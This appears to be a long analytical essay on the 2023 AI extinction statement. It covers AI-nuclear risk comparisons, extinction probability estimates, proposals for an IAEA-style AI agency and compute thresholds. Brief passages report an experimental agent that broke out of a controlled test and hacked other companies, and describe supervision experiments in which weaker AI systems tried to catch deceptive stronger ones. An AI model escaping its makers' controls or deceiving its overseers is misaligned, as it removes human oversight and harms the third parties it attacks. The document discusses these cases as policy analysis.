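The center's preamble to the statement narrows "AI" a little, to "advanced AI". Hendrycks separately named some mechanisms of harm, including new bioweapons, in an email to CBS MoneyWatch that Bova (2023) quoted in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*. The statement people signed included neither the preamble nor these mechanisms.

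The statement they signed ranks AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but dangers can share a rank without being alike. Suppose, with invented figures, that one danger has a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people and another has a 20 percent chance of killing 400 million. Multiplying chance by deaths gives 80 million expected deaths for each. A government could reasonably give both the same priority even if one were a machine and the other a virus. Someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent will rank the first danger far higher. The ranking may change again if they consider how much a government can do to reduce each danger.

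Many readers took the sentence to mean more than that, partly because of how the Center for AI Safety presented it. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) had the headline "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", quoted Oppenheimer, and included a call from Hendrycks for the sort of conversations that nuclear scientists had before they built the bomb. Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* was typical of the coverage. "On par" could mean equally likely, equally deadly or equally urgent, and the signatories had committed themselves only to something like the last.

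At least one signatory misread it in the opposite direction. Two days later, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had signed because he looked at the list of dangers and thought AI belonged "in the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons. "Clearly I should have focused on the word 'extinction,'" he wrote, and he resolved not to sign group statements again. His case is a reason to be cautious about citing the signatories as a count of experts who expect human extinction, or even take it seriously.

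Schneier's reading was natural, because the statement lists extinction by AI alongside two dangers that would probably leave survivors. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* makes this case for nuclear war, and no pandemic has come close to causing extinction.

### Nuclear war or nuclear winter

In February 2024, security researchers Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack objected to the comparison in *Today's AI Threat*, an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They argued that equating AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack relies on an early Cold War picture of nuclear danger, in which a nuclear war would end everything but everyone is safe until one starts. Scientists later worked out that many of the deaths would come more slowly. Smoke from burning cities would rise high enough to dim the sun for years, causing a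 nuclear winter in which harvests would fail and people would starve in countries that no bomb had hit.

Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack think AI's harm will spread from one system to another in ways that are hard to predict. They think this has already begun with disinformation, political polarisation and fake media that weaken people's shared sense of what is real. They also warn that all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous behaviour of the nuclear arms race.

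This is a good objection to the headlines but a weaker one to the statement itself, since "nuclear war" covers nuclear winter as well as the blasts. Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University and one of the best-known researchers on nuclear winter, signed the statement. Comparing AI to nuclear winter is also difficult because climate scientists can model how far a given quantity of soot would lower temperatures, while nobody has a comparable model of how fake videos would lead to the collapse of a society, let alone to extinction. Even for nuclear winter, the risk from smaller wars is uncertain. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter* (2026), the editors asked specialists whether any nuclear war can be counted on to stay below the threshold for nuclear winter, given the risk of escalation.

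If Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack are right that the danger is a cascade, though, the remedy would be to watch many systems and repair them as they weaken, rather than to prevent one all-or-nothing event. There would also be no single moment when anyone could say the danger had arrived.

### Dangers that nobody has seen

Critics also pointed out that everyone knows what a nuclear weapon does. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, list ten similarities and ten differences between the two technologies. One difference is that AI "has not yet caused mass deaths", but they do not conclude that governments should wait. They write that states built nuclear controls after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that people must hope controlling AI will not take a similar lesson.

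Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) drew a sharper conclusion the week the statement came out. Global priorities should be urgent as well as important, they argued, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. Their argument then offers the signatories two options:

1. If existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads who signed should shut down their data centres at once.
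2. If such a system is a long way off and needs a scientific advance that nobody can foresee, then harms that AI is already causing should come first.

They suspected that most signatories believed the second. But there is a position in between, which Muehlhauser had taken in 2014: work on a distant danger may have to start early. Altman and the other company heads are harder to defend on this point, as they were racing to build the systems they warned about. (Whether such warnings also serve the companies is a separate dispute.)

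In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues examine how AI could cause human extinction, which the statement did not explain. They call extinction by a rogue superintelligence possible but very unlikely, because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. A machine that wiped us out would soon stop working, unless someone had first automated mines, power stations, chip factories and shipping. Each step would take years and be visible, giving people "checkpoints" at which to reconsider. Richards and colleagues accept that AI could kill millions by accident, for example through a faulty system in charge of nuclear weapons, and note that a stupid machine would be more likely to do this than a clever one.

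They also compare the case for acting on a tiny chance of extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because any chance of an infinitely bad hell outweighs everything else. That criticism works against anyone who relies on a tiny probability, but many signatories do not think the probability is tiny, so their case does not depend on an infinite loss. The checkpoints are a better argument, though they work only if people notice the warning signs and are willing to stop.

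Andrew Ng, who had joked about overpopulation on Mars, was puzzled. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter to his readers, he said he respected the scientists who had signed the statement, and he asked for a conversation about realistic risks.

Hendrycks defended the statement by saying that the public was not thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. In its newsletter a week after the statement, the Center for AI Safety wrote that AI's various dangers often share a remedy. For instance, a law making developers liable for what their systems do would cover both copyright infringement and chemical weapons. This partly answers the worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

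At a conference in Cannes in 2024, LeCun called the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons "ridiculous" because, according to Wodecki (2024) in *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons*, he thought AI makes people smarter while nuclear weapons exist to destroy cities. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute answered that nobody was claiming certainty, only that AI might lead to disaster. LeCun was talking about what the technology is for and Brakel about what it might do, so neither remark refutes the other.

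The distinction between demonstrated and hypothetical dangers is also not clear-cut, because no one has demonstrated that nuclear war could end humanity. People who think it could are reasoning from physics and climate models, though they can start from measurements of blast, fire and soot.

### Three in a million

Physicists once had to judge a danger of extinction before anything had demonstrated it. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, who was working on early bomb designs, wondered whether the heat of a nuclear explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy from that fusion would heat the surrounding air, which might then fuse too, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

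The calculation compared how fast hot gas radiates energy away with how fast fusion supplies it. The fire can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the gas loses it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller reported in 1946 that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered, so a fire would go out. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and rested on limited experimental data.

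They calculated a margin of safety, not a probability. The famous probability comes from Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the Chicago part of the Manhattan Project. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him and reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had checked Teller's idea in 1942, later denied that such a figure had ever existed, because he considered the reaction impossible.

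Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are much higher than Compton's limit. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about politics and economics, spent months trying to persuade one another. In a larger survey in late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 published AI researchers a broader question, about the risk of extinction or an equally permanent loss of human power.

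| Who | Median chance | Multiple of Compton's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compton's limit, as Buck reported it | 0.0003% | 1 |
| Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | about 1,270 |
| AI experts in the tournament, extinction by 2100 | 3% | 10,000 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | 5% | about 16,700 |

Even the more sceptical group gave a figure more than a thousand times the limit. Anyone who accepts both the limit and the estimates should conclude that building such AI is indefensible at present. But Compton's limit applied to a single known physical process, while the estimates cover everything that companies, governments and machines might do over decades. His three in a million was also probably too confident, because experts cannot be that sure they have made no mistakes. In 1954 American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded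 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients.

The tournament also allows a direct check of the statement's ranking. The superforecasters ranked AI above or below nuclear war depending on the harm. They thought extinction by AI was about five times as likely as extinction by nuclear war, but for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, they gave nuclear war a probability of about 4 percent and AI about 2 percent.

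In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed that AI companies each calculate the probability that people lose control of superintelligence. He calls this probability the "Compton constant", after the physicists' calculation of the danger of the atomic bomb before it was tested. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He thought that if several companies agreed on a method and an answer, they would create political pressure for safety rules.

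Tegmark's own estimate is about a 90 percent chance of losing control of AI if companies race to build superintelligence. It draws on work with three students in which weaker AI systems tried to supervise stronger ones in games of deception and debate. When the gap in ability was large, the supervisors succeeded about half the time in the game where they did best and far less often in the others. Such experiments are useful because they can show which kinds of supervision fail first, but going from games between language models to the fate of the world is a matter of judgement. The estimate doesn't belong in the table above because it is for loss of control, not extinction.

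The risk from AI raises a moral question as well as a numerical one. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing you and your family. Nearly everyone would refuse. Unlike AI developers, the driver at least asks the people whose lives are at risk.

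### Whether the numbers mean anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore figures like these. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways of justifying a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count past cases, as a car insurer does, but no past event is much like extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. But an asteroid is a purely physical system, whereas the future of AI depends on inventions and politics. The third is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

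By this classification the ignition calculation belongs with the asteroids, and Tegmark's Compton constant does not.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that even forecasters with the best records may be unreliable on rare risks. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another knows it too but never gives a figure below 1 percent, and so exaggerates every rare danger, some of them enormously. With a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. We therefore can't use a good record on elections to judge whether someone's 1 percent estimate for extinction should have been one in a million. Some scoring rules also encourage exaggeration, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

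The 2023 survey supports their doubts. The median answer was 5 percent when researchers asked about the chance of AI causing a disaster, but 10 percent when they asked specifically about disaster through human inability to control AI. The second chance cannot be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a disaster.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a good case against treating 3 percent, or 90, as a measurement. Their case doesn't show that the danger is small, because a guess of one in a million has no better foundation. A government also can't avoid the question by declining to give a number. If it restricts AI, it gives up some benefits to guard against a danger that may not exist, and if it does nothing, it has in effect judged the danger small enough to live with. Their more persuasive point is about legitimacy. A state that limits what people may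 do owes them reasons, and "an expert feels it is 10 percent" is a poor one. This favours measures that would be worth having under many different estimates, and it makes drastic measures hard to justify by a probability alone.

### Signatories and critics in 2026

Some signatories now go well beyond the sentence they signed. Krueger told the Canadian parliament that superintelligence was perhaps five years away and that slowing or pausing AI internationally should be every nation's first foreign policy priority. He said one way to do this would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. In Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* he calls the end of humanity "more likely than not" on the present course. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026) ranks extinction by AI above the dangers that the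 2023 statement placed alongside it.

The appeals have also become more specific. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public wants it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 scientists and senior staff at AI companies asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI. Democracy Now! reported this request alongside OpenAI's disclosure that an experimental agent had broken out of a supposedly controlled test and hacked into several other companies. Though far from extinction, the incident is an observed case of an AI system getting past its makers' controls, which the 2023 signatories did not have.

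Critics have changed their positions less. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that very capable AI could pose extreme risks but prioritizes more urgent harms because researchers have limited resources. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the International AI Safety Report, an expert review, found in 2026 that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

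Estimates of the risk have not converged either. Axios reports that Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent and Hinton at 10 to 20 percent. Hinton added that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". LeCun, who has since left Meta to found AMI Labs, agrees that these numbers are guesses and considers doom by AI "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

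## The proposal for an atomic energy agency for AI

On 22 May, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman wrote with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed "something like an IAEA" for projects to build superintelligence. The sentence that Altman and the other company heads signed on 30 May proposed no remedy.

An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether the systems met safety standards, and restrict how companies deployed and secured them. The three authors thought that tracking computing power and electricity use gave some hope that this could work. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them by law.

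Unlike most people who compare AI to nuclear technology, Altman and his co-founders specified which systems they meant. The agency would deal with future machines "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They excluded the models of the day, whose risks they likened to those of other internet technologies. This suited OpenAI because it exempted all the company's products.

They also wrote that stopping superintelligence altogether would take "something like a global surveillance regime", because it gets cheaper to build every year and more groups are trying. This is a reason to doubt their own proposal, since an agency would need much of the same surveillance to find every project above a threshold. Falling costs would make its job harder too.

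In June 2023, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, backed the idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Altman also suggested an equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to Klyman and Piliero. The commission is a national regulator that licenses and inspects nuclear power plants in the United States, whereas the IAEA checks on governments. Hassabis pointed to the IAEA as a guide in 2025 when an interviewer asked him about Oppenheimer.

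### How inspectors keep track of uranium

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agency's checks resemble a bank audit.

1. The state declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it, and keeps accounts of everything that enters and leaves.
2. Inspectors compare the accounts with the material. They count fuel rods, weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened or moved a container between visits.
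3. Inspectors subtract what they measured from what the accounts say should be there. They call the difference "material unaccounted for".
4. They judge the difference against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium.
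5. If the state cannot explain a serious discrepancy, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 110 kg. Its accounts should show 310 kg. If inspectors measure 307 kg, the missing 3 kg may be stuck in the pipes or due to measurement error. If they measure 299 kg, the gap of 11 kg is more than a significant quantity. The method is less reliable at very large plants. If 8,000 kg passes through each year, a measurement error of 1 percent could hide the loss of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, so the agency also needs seals and cameras.

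The audit covers only what a state declares. In *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, an article for the London research institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) point out that inspectors can also expose secret work by detecting tiny traces of nuclear material. Afina and Lewis call the agency's record extraordinarily successful, apart from Iraq in the late 1980s, and credit it with helping to prevent proliferation, including "thus far" in Iran.

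The IAEA is now a weaker example, because it depends on governments letting its inspectors in. In September 2026 its head, Rafael Grossi, said that it had withdrawn its inspectors from Iran. Apart from one visit to the Bushehr power station in June, it had checked nothing on the ground there for more than six months, according to *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı.

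The IAEA has no general right to inspect the countries with the most advanced nuclear programmes. Compulsory safeguards apply to states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China, which lead in AI and are two of those five. Proponents of an IAEA for AI are therefore asking the great powers to accept inspections that the IAEA has never been able to impose on them.

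### Chips, training and weights

The usual analogy compares advanced chips to fissile material, training to the enrichment that makes uranium usable in a bomb, and a model's weights to the weapon. The weights are the model's adjustable numbers, and whoever has them can run the model.

| Nuclear | AI | What matches | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips | Physical, expensive, few suppliers | Chips give off no radiation, and training does not use them up |
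| Enrichment | Training | Needs a large plant and a lot of electricity | No measurable line separates civilian from dangerous training |
| Bomb | Model weights | The product that people fear | Anyone who has the file can copy it |
| Significant quantity | Limit on training compute | A number that inspectors can check | The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling |

Even critics of the comparison accept part of the first row. Horowitz and Kahn note that Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced chips, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their manufacture and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Klyman and Piliero add that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

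Inspectors would also have a fair chance of finding a large training run, because it needs so many chips and so much power. A site with 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and doing useful work 40 percent of the time, performs 8 × 10^18 operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations would therefore take about 145 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would draw 28 megawatts, as much as a small town. Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites a study by Mauricio Baker that reaches a similar conclusion from the history of arms control. Baker thinks that checking compliance with an AI treaty might be no harder than it was for the nuclear treaties that worked, provided that inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance.

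But chips resemble centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, more than they resemble uranium. A chip stays in the rack after each job and can be used for another, whereas uranium becomes part of the bomb. An inspector who accounts for all of a country's plutonium can conclude that nobody has made a bomb from it, but accounting for every chip shows only that none has been removed. To find out how the chips had been used, the agency would need trustworthy records, which companies regard as commercial secrets.

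Weights cause an even bigger problem for the audit. If a thief takes 25 kg of uranium, the owner has 25 kg less, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte and fits on a pocket drive. Once a company publishes its weights, no one can guard them. Klyman and Piliero add that people can cheaply remove a published model's safeguards by training it a little further on dangerous data.

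Nuclear inspectors can also measure how close a civilian programme is to a military one. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons designers want about 90 percent. Klyman and Piliero find no such dividing line between civilian and military use in AI, where a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Horowitz and Kahn go further and say that AI is "not a weapon at all". This objection is weaker than it seems, because reactors are not weapons either, and the IAEA spends most of its effort on civilian sites. Civilian use is a problem for an AI agency because inspectors would not know what to measure.

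An atomic energy agency for AI would deal mostly with companies rather than governments. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. A government can declare its own uranium, but it may not know what a company has trained on rented computers in another country.

### The shrinking threshold

OpenAI's post proposed setting the threshold by either capability or compute. The two are interchangeable only while a given amount of compute yields the same capability, and researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would take 10^26 ÷ 6^t operations in t years.

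President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same threshold. The table compares that threshold with the IAEA's quantity for uranium, using the data centre described above.

| Years after setting the limit | Uranium-235 in a significant quantity | Operations for the same ability | Chips for a 145-day run |
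|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 kg | 10^26 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 25 kg | 1.7 × 10^25 | about 3,300 |
| 2 | 25 kg | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 560 |
| 3 | 25 kg | 4.6 × 10^23 | about 90 |

After two years, a developer needs 1/36 of the compute. A project that once filled a data centre fits into a large room and, at 1/36 of the limit, is no longer subject to inspection. Even if efficiency only tripled each year, the developer would need just a ninth of the compute after two years, still well below the limit. Bomb designers have also learned to use less material, and some critics think that the IAEA's quantities should be several times lower. But those savings took decades, and physics limits how far they can go.

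A limit of 10^26 training operations already misses some frontier models, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on 4 December 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in it that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, which suggests that inspectors could not rely on outside estimates.

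The agency could lower the limit each year, but after two years it would have to watch every cluster of 560 chips instead of every cluster of 20,000, and there are far more small clusters than large ones. It could test capability directly, as the OpenAI post allowed, but only once a company had at least partly trained the model. Counting chips would still have some value, because companies need them for the experiments that make algorithms more efficient. Kaplan, in the same article, called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But this is a better argument for monitoring a company's total computing power than for limiting single training runs.

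### The case against the model

Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis object to the motive for the agency as well as its methods. They write that nuclear weapons posed a "known, quantifiable existential risk" from early on, and fear of nuclear war drove governments to create the IAEA. In 2023 they saw no hard scientific evidence of a comparable danger from AI, and they thought talk of one distracted people from harms already under way. Their claim that fewer than 100 nuclear weapons could destroy the conditions for human life goes well beyond what most research on nuclear winter supports. Their argument about inspection doesn't depend on this claim, though, because software would be just as hard to contain if the danger from AI were certain.

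They would prefer something like the US Food and Drug Administration, with companies releasing products in stages after audits and risk assessments. Internationally, they recommend a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses evidence but does not carry out inspections. But a regulator that supervises products as they go on sale would not oversee a powerful model that a company kept for its own use, and such a model could still escape control or be stolen by a spy.

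Horowitz and Kahn's main objection is economic. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, a group of suppliers that shares material with some countries and denies it to others. A cartel works only if outsiders cannot get the goods elsewhere. Smugglers have already taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own, and a freely available model slightly behind the best may be good enough for most military and criminal purposes. Horowitz and Kahn think pursuing an IAEA for AI takes time away from more practical work, such as developing standards like those the International Civil Aviation Organization sets for airlines.

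Having many chip suppliers is more damaging to a plan for denying AI to other countries than to a plan for monitoring those who build it. An inspectorate needs to know where the large computing clusters are, and it can learn this without controlling the chip supply as long as suppliers report their sales. Smuggling hurts both plans, because smuggled chips end up in places that nobody declares.

Critics also point out that no event like Hiroshima has united opinion on AI. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the nuclear regime to a "unique global consensus" that followed the use of the bomb. But agreement came slowly. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under the control of an international authority. According to one of the studies in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The IAEA opened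 twelve years after Hiroshima, and states did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968.

By then the superpowers had a more immediate reason to cooperate. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a forecast by the US defence secretary Robert McNamara that eight more states, including Sweden, Australia and Japan, might have nuclear weapons by 1973. The United States and the Soviet Union did not want that, and began negotiating in earnest in 1965. On this account, the great powers accepted inspections of other countries when they came to fear the spread of the weapon more than they valued their own freedom of action, so the lack of an AI Hiroshima may matter less than the critics think. That change took two decades with the bomb, and it is hard to predict whether the United States and China will come to see AI in the same way.

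### The proposal in 2026

Support for an inspectorate grew in 2026, but its supporters increasingly modelled it on institutions other than the IAEA. In July Altman argued in the *Financial Times* for an IAEA for AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes his version as a US-led international forum, which is open to the objection that the Soviet Union made to the Baruch Plan. Amodei wanted a US agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block a model's release.

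Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers pay for and run their own supervision under federal oversight. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In August Hassabis gave up the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind. 凤凰网's *美媒：DeepMind CEO卸任前推动成立AI安全机构，已与美财长等讨论* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, says he had compared the planned body to the IAEA in conversation with his peers.

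FINRA is a private organisation that brokers fund, while the IAEA belongs to states that have signed its statute. People expect a body like FINRA to have membership fees and a rulebook, rather than the treaties and inspectors they associate with the IAEA. If the report is right, Hassabis mentioned the IAEA to convey how serious the matter was, and FINRA to describe what he wanted to build.

Grossi, who runs the IAEA, told the Russian state news agency РИА Новости that he was no great supporter of what people call AI governance (*Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026). He asked how anyone could group together what was happening in Russia, China and the United States and pretend to govern it. He preferred to agree on minimum guarantees with the leading companies, much as his agency works with Rosatom. But Rosatom belongs to the Russian state, while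 most of the leading AI companies are private. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin, a scholar at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, thought an IAEA for AI unlikely because verification was technically almost impossible.

Other public figures used the nuclear precedent more loosely. Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate to succeed Guterres, called for governments to regulate AI as they regulate nuclear weapons, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian report. Governments regulate nuclear weapons by letting five states keep them and asking the rest not to have them. She is unlikely to have meant this, since she also said that everyone should have a voice. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the organisation that inspects chemical weapons, used the precedent more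 modestly in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), as evidence that the world has governed global risks before.

Guterres had moved away from the single model. On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted them to share information about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that people trust "aviation, medicine, nuclear energy and beyond" because governments held the makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Nuclear technology was one of several examples he gave, and he was referring to energy rather than weapons.

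Participants in Barbados also proposed shared regional pools of chips for poorer countries. This resembles the help with peaceful technology that was part of the nuclear bargain, which OpenAI left out of its post. President Eisenhower included such help when he proposed the IAEA in his 1953 Atoms for Peace speech. A country with no frontier AI company has little reason to join an agency that only inspects.

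By the end of November no government had created such an agency. The main American step was a September agreement between President Trump and some executives. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes it as based mainly on self-regulation.

### Hatz's defence of the comparison

Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, thinks critics overemphasize the differences between nuclear technology and AI. She searched academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language works that draw on nuclear history or strategy for lessons on governing AI, and then followed up their references. She left out works that mention the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory, works without recommendations, and works whose only proposal is to extend existing agreements to military AI. She sorted the remaining 43 into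 four problem areas.

- **The early years of a technology.** Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project finds that Soviet spies got its secrets despite the tight security at Los Alamos. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work until the last stretch, counting on secrecy to keep rivals far behind.
- **Security and strategy.** Several authors adapt ideas about deterrence between states. Others model races. Stafford and colleagues find that spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.
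- **International institutions.** This area includes the IAEA proposals. Most of the studies also stress the model's limits, and many reject copying any single institution.
- **Safety rules within a country.** Some authors borrow from the regulation of nuclear power the principle that developers must show in advance that risks stay below a set level. Others study how the industry reports accidents and who pays for them.

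The scholars mostly agree with the critics about the agency itself, but Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison has other uses. It provides concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe exactly how an AI race differs from a nuclear one. It also provides warnings, because people can learn from finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Finally, it makes it possible to discuss bold options. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control of atomic energy, so a similar proposal for AI has a respectable precedent.

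She makes a persuasive case for using the comparison in research. Ord's argument about secrecy is useful even though spies steal software differently from bomb designs. But her rules for choosing works favour this conclusion. Someone who examined the comparison, found nothing useful in it and recommended nothing would not be among the 43. The review therefore shows how the comparison helps scholars who use it, but not how often it fails to help.

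The defence is much weaker for public speech. Concepts and warnings help only people who learn the details. A reader can learn from the failure of the Baruch Plan to distrust a plan led by one great power, but only if someone explains the plan and why it failed. A listener who hears that the world should regulate AI like nuclear weapons gets no such explanation, and will probably assume that the two technologies are alike in whatever way the remedy requires. Hatz says her three functions do not need close similarity. But a politician who calls for an IAEA for AI is proposing an institution, and whether it would work depends on the similarities that the critics question.

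Her third function, making bold options easier to discuss, does work in public debate. An inspectorate with power over the world's richest companies sounds less far-fetched when people remember that inspectors already enter uranium plants. But listeners may take the precedent as evidence that the new agency would work, when it shows only that governments once agreed to something ambitious.

Hatz claims only that the comparison's "scholarly utility is clear". She adds that scholars should keep studying it because policymakers already use it. That justifies examining what politicians say about nuclear history, but not encouraging them to say more. She reviewed how researchers use the comparison and did not study how audiences understand it.

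Still, a public comparison can meet her standard. In 2023 Altman and his co-founders specified which systems their proposed agency would cover, what its inspectors could do and what they would measure. Critics could then work out that a compute threshold would fall over time and that inspectors counting chips could miss model weights. Nobody can test "regulate AI like nuclear weapons" this way until the speaker says which nuclear rules they mean.

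## The Manhattan Project and nuclear deterrence as models for national AI strategy

Supporters of an atomic energy agency for AI want to copy the nuclear inspections that governments accepted. Others in Washington prefer to copy the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the bomb before any other country could. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, published its *2024 Report to Congress* on 19 November 2024. The first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

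According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The first half of that definition is the usual meaning of AGI, but the second half is closer to superintelligence. A government funding such a system needs to know which of the two it is buying, since one that matches an average office worker would not obviously change the balance of power.

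Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already forecast in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because "no startup can handle superintelligence".

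### Several projects with one name

On 28 February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, visited Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium. "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," he said, according to WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*, and he called it critical that the United States win this race too. He was there to launch a session that brought OpenAI staff together with more than 1,000 of his department's scientists. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) included statements from Wright and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

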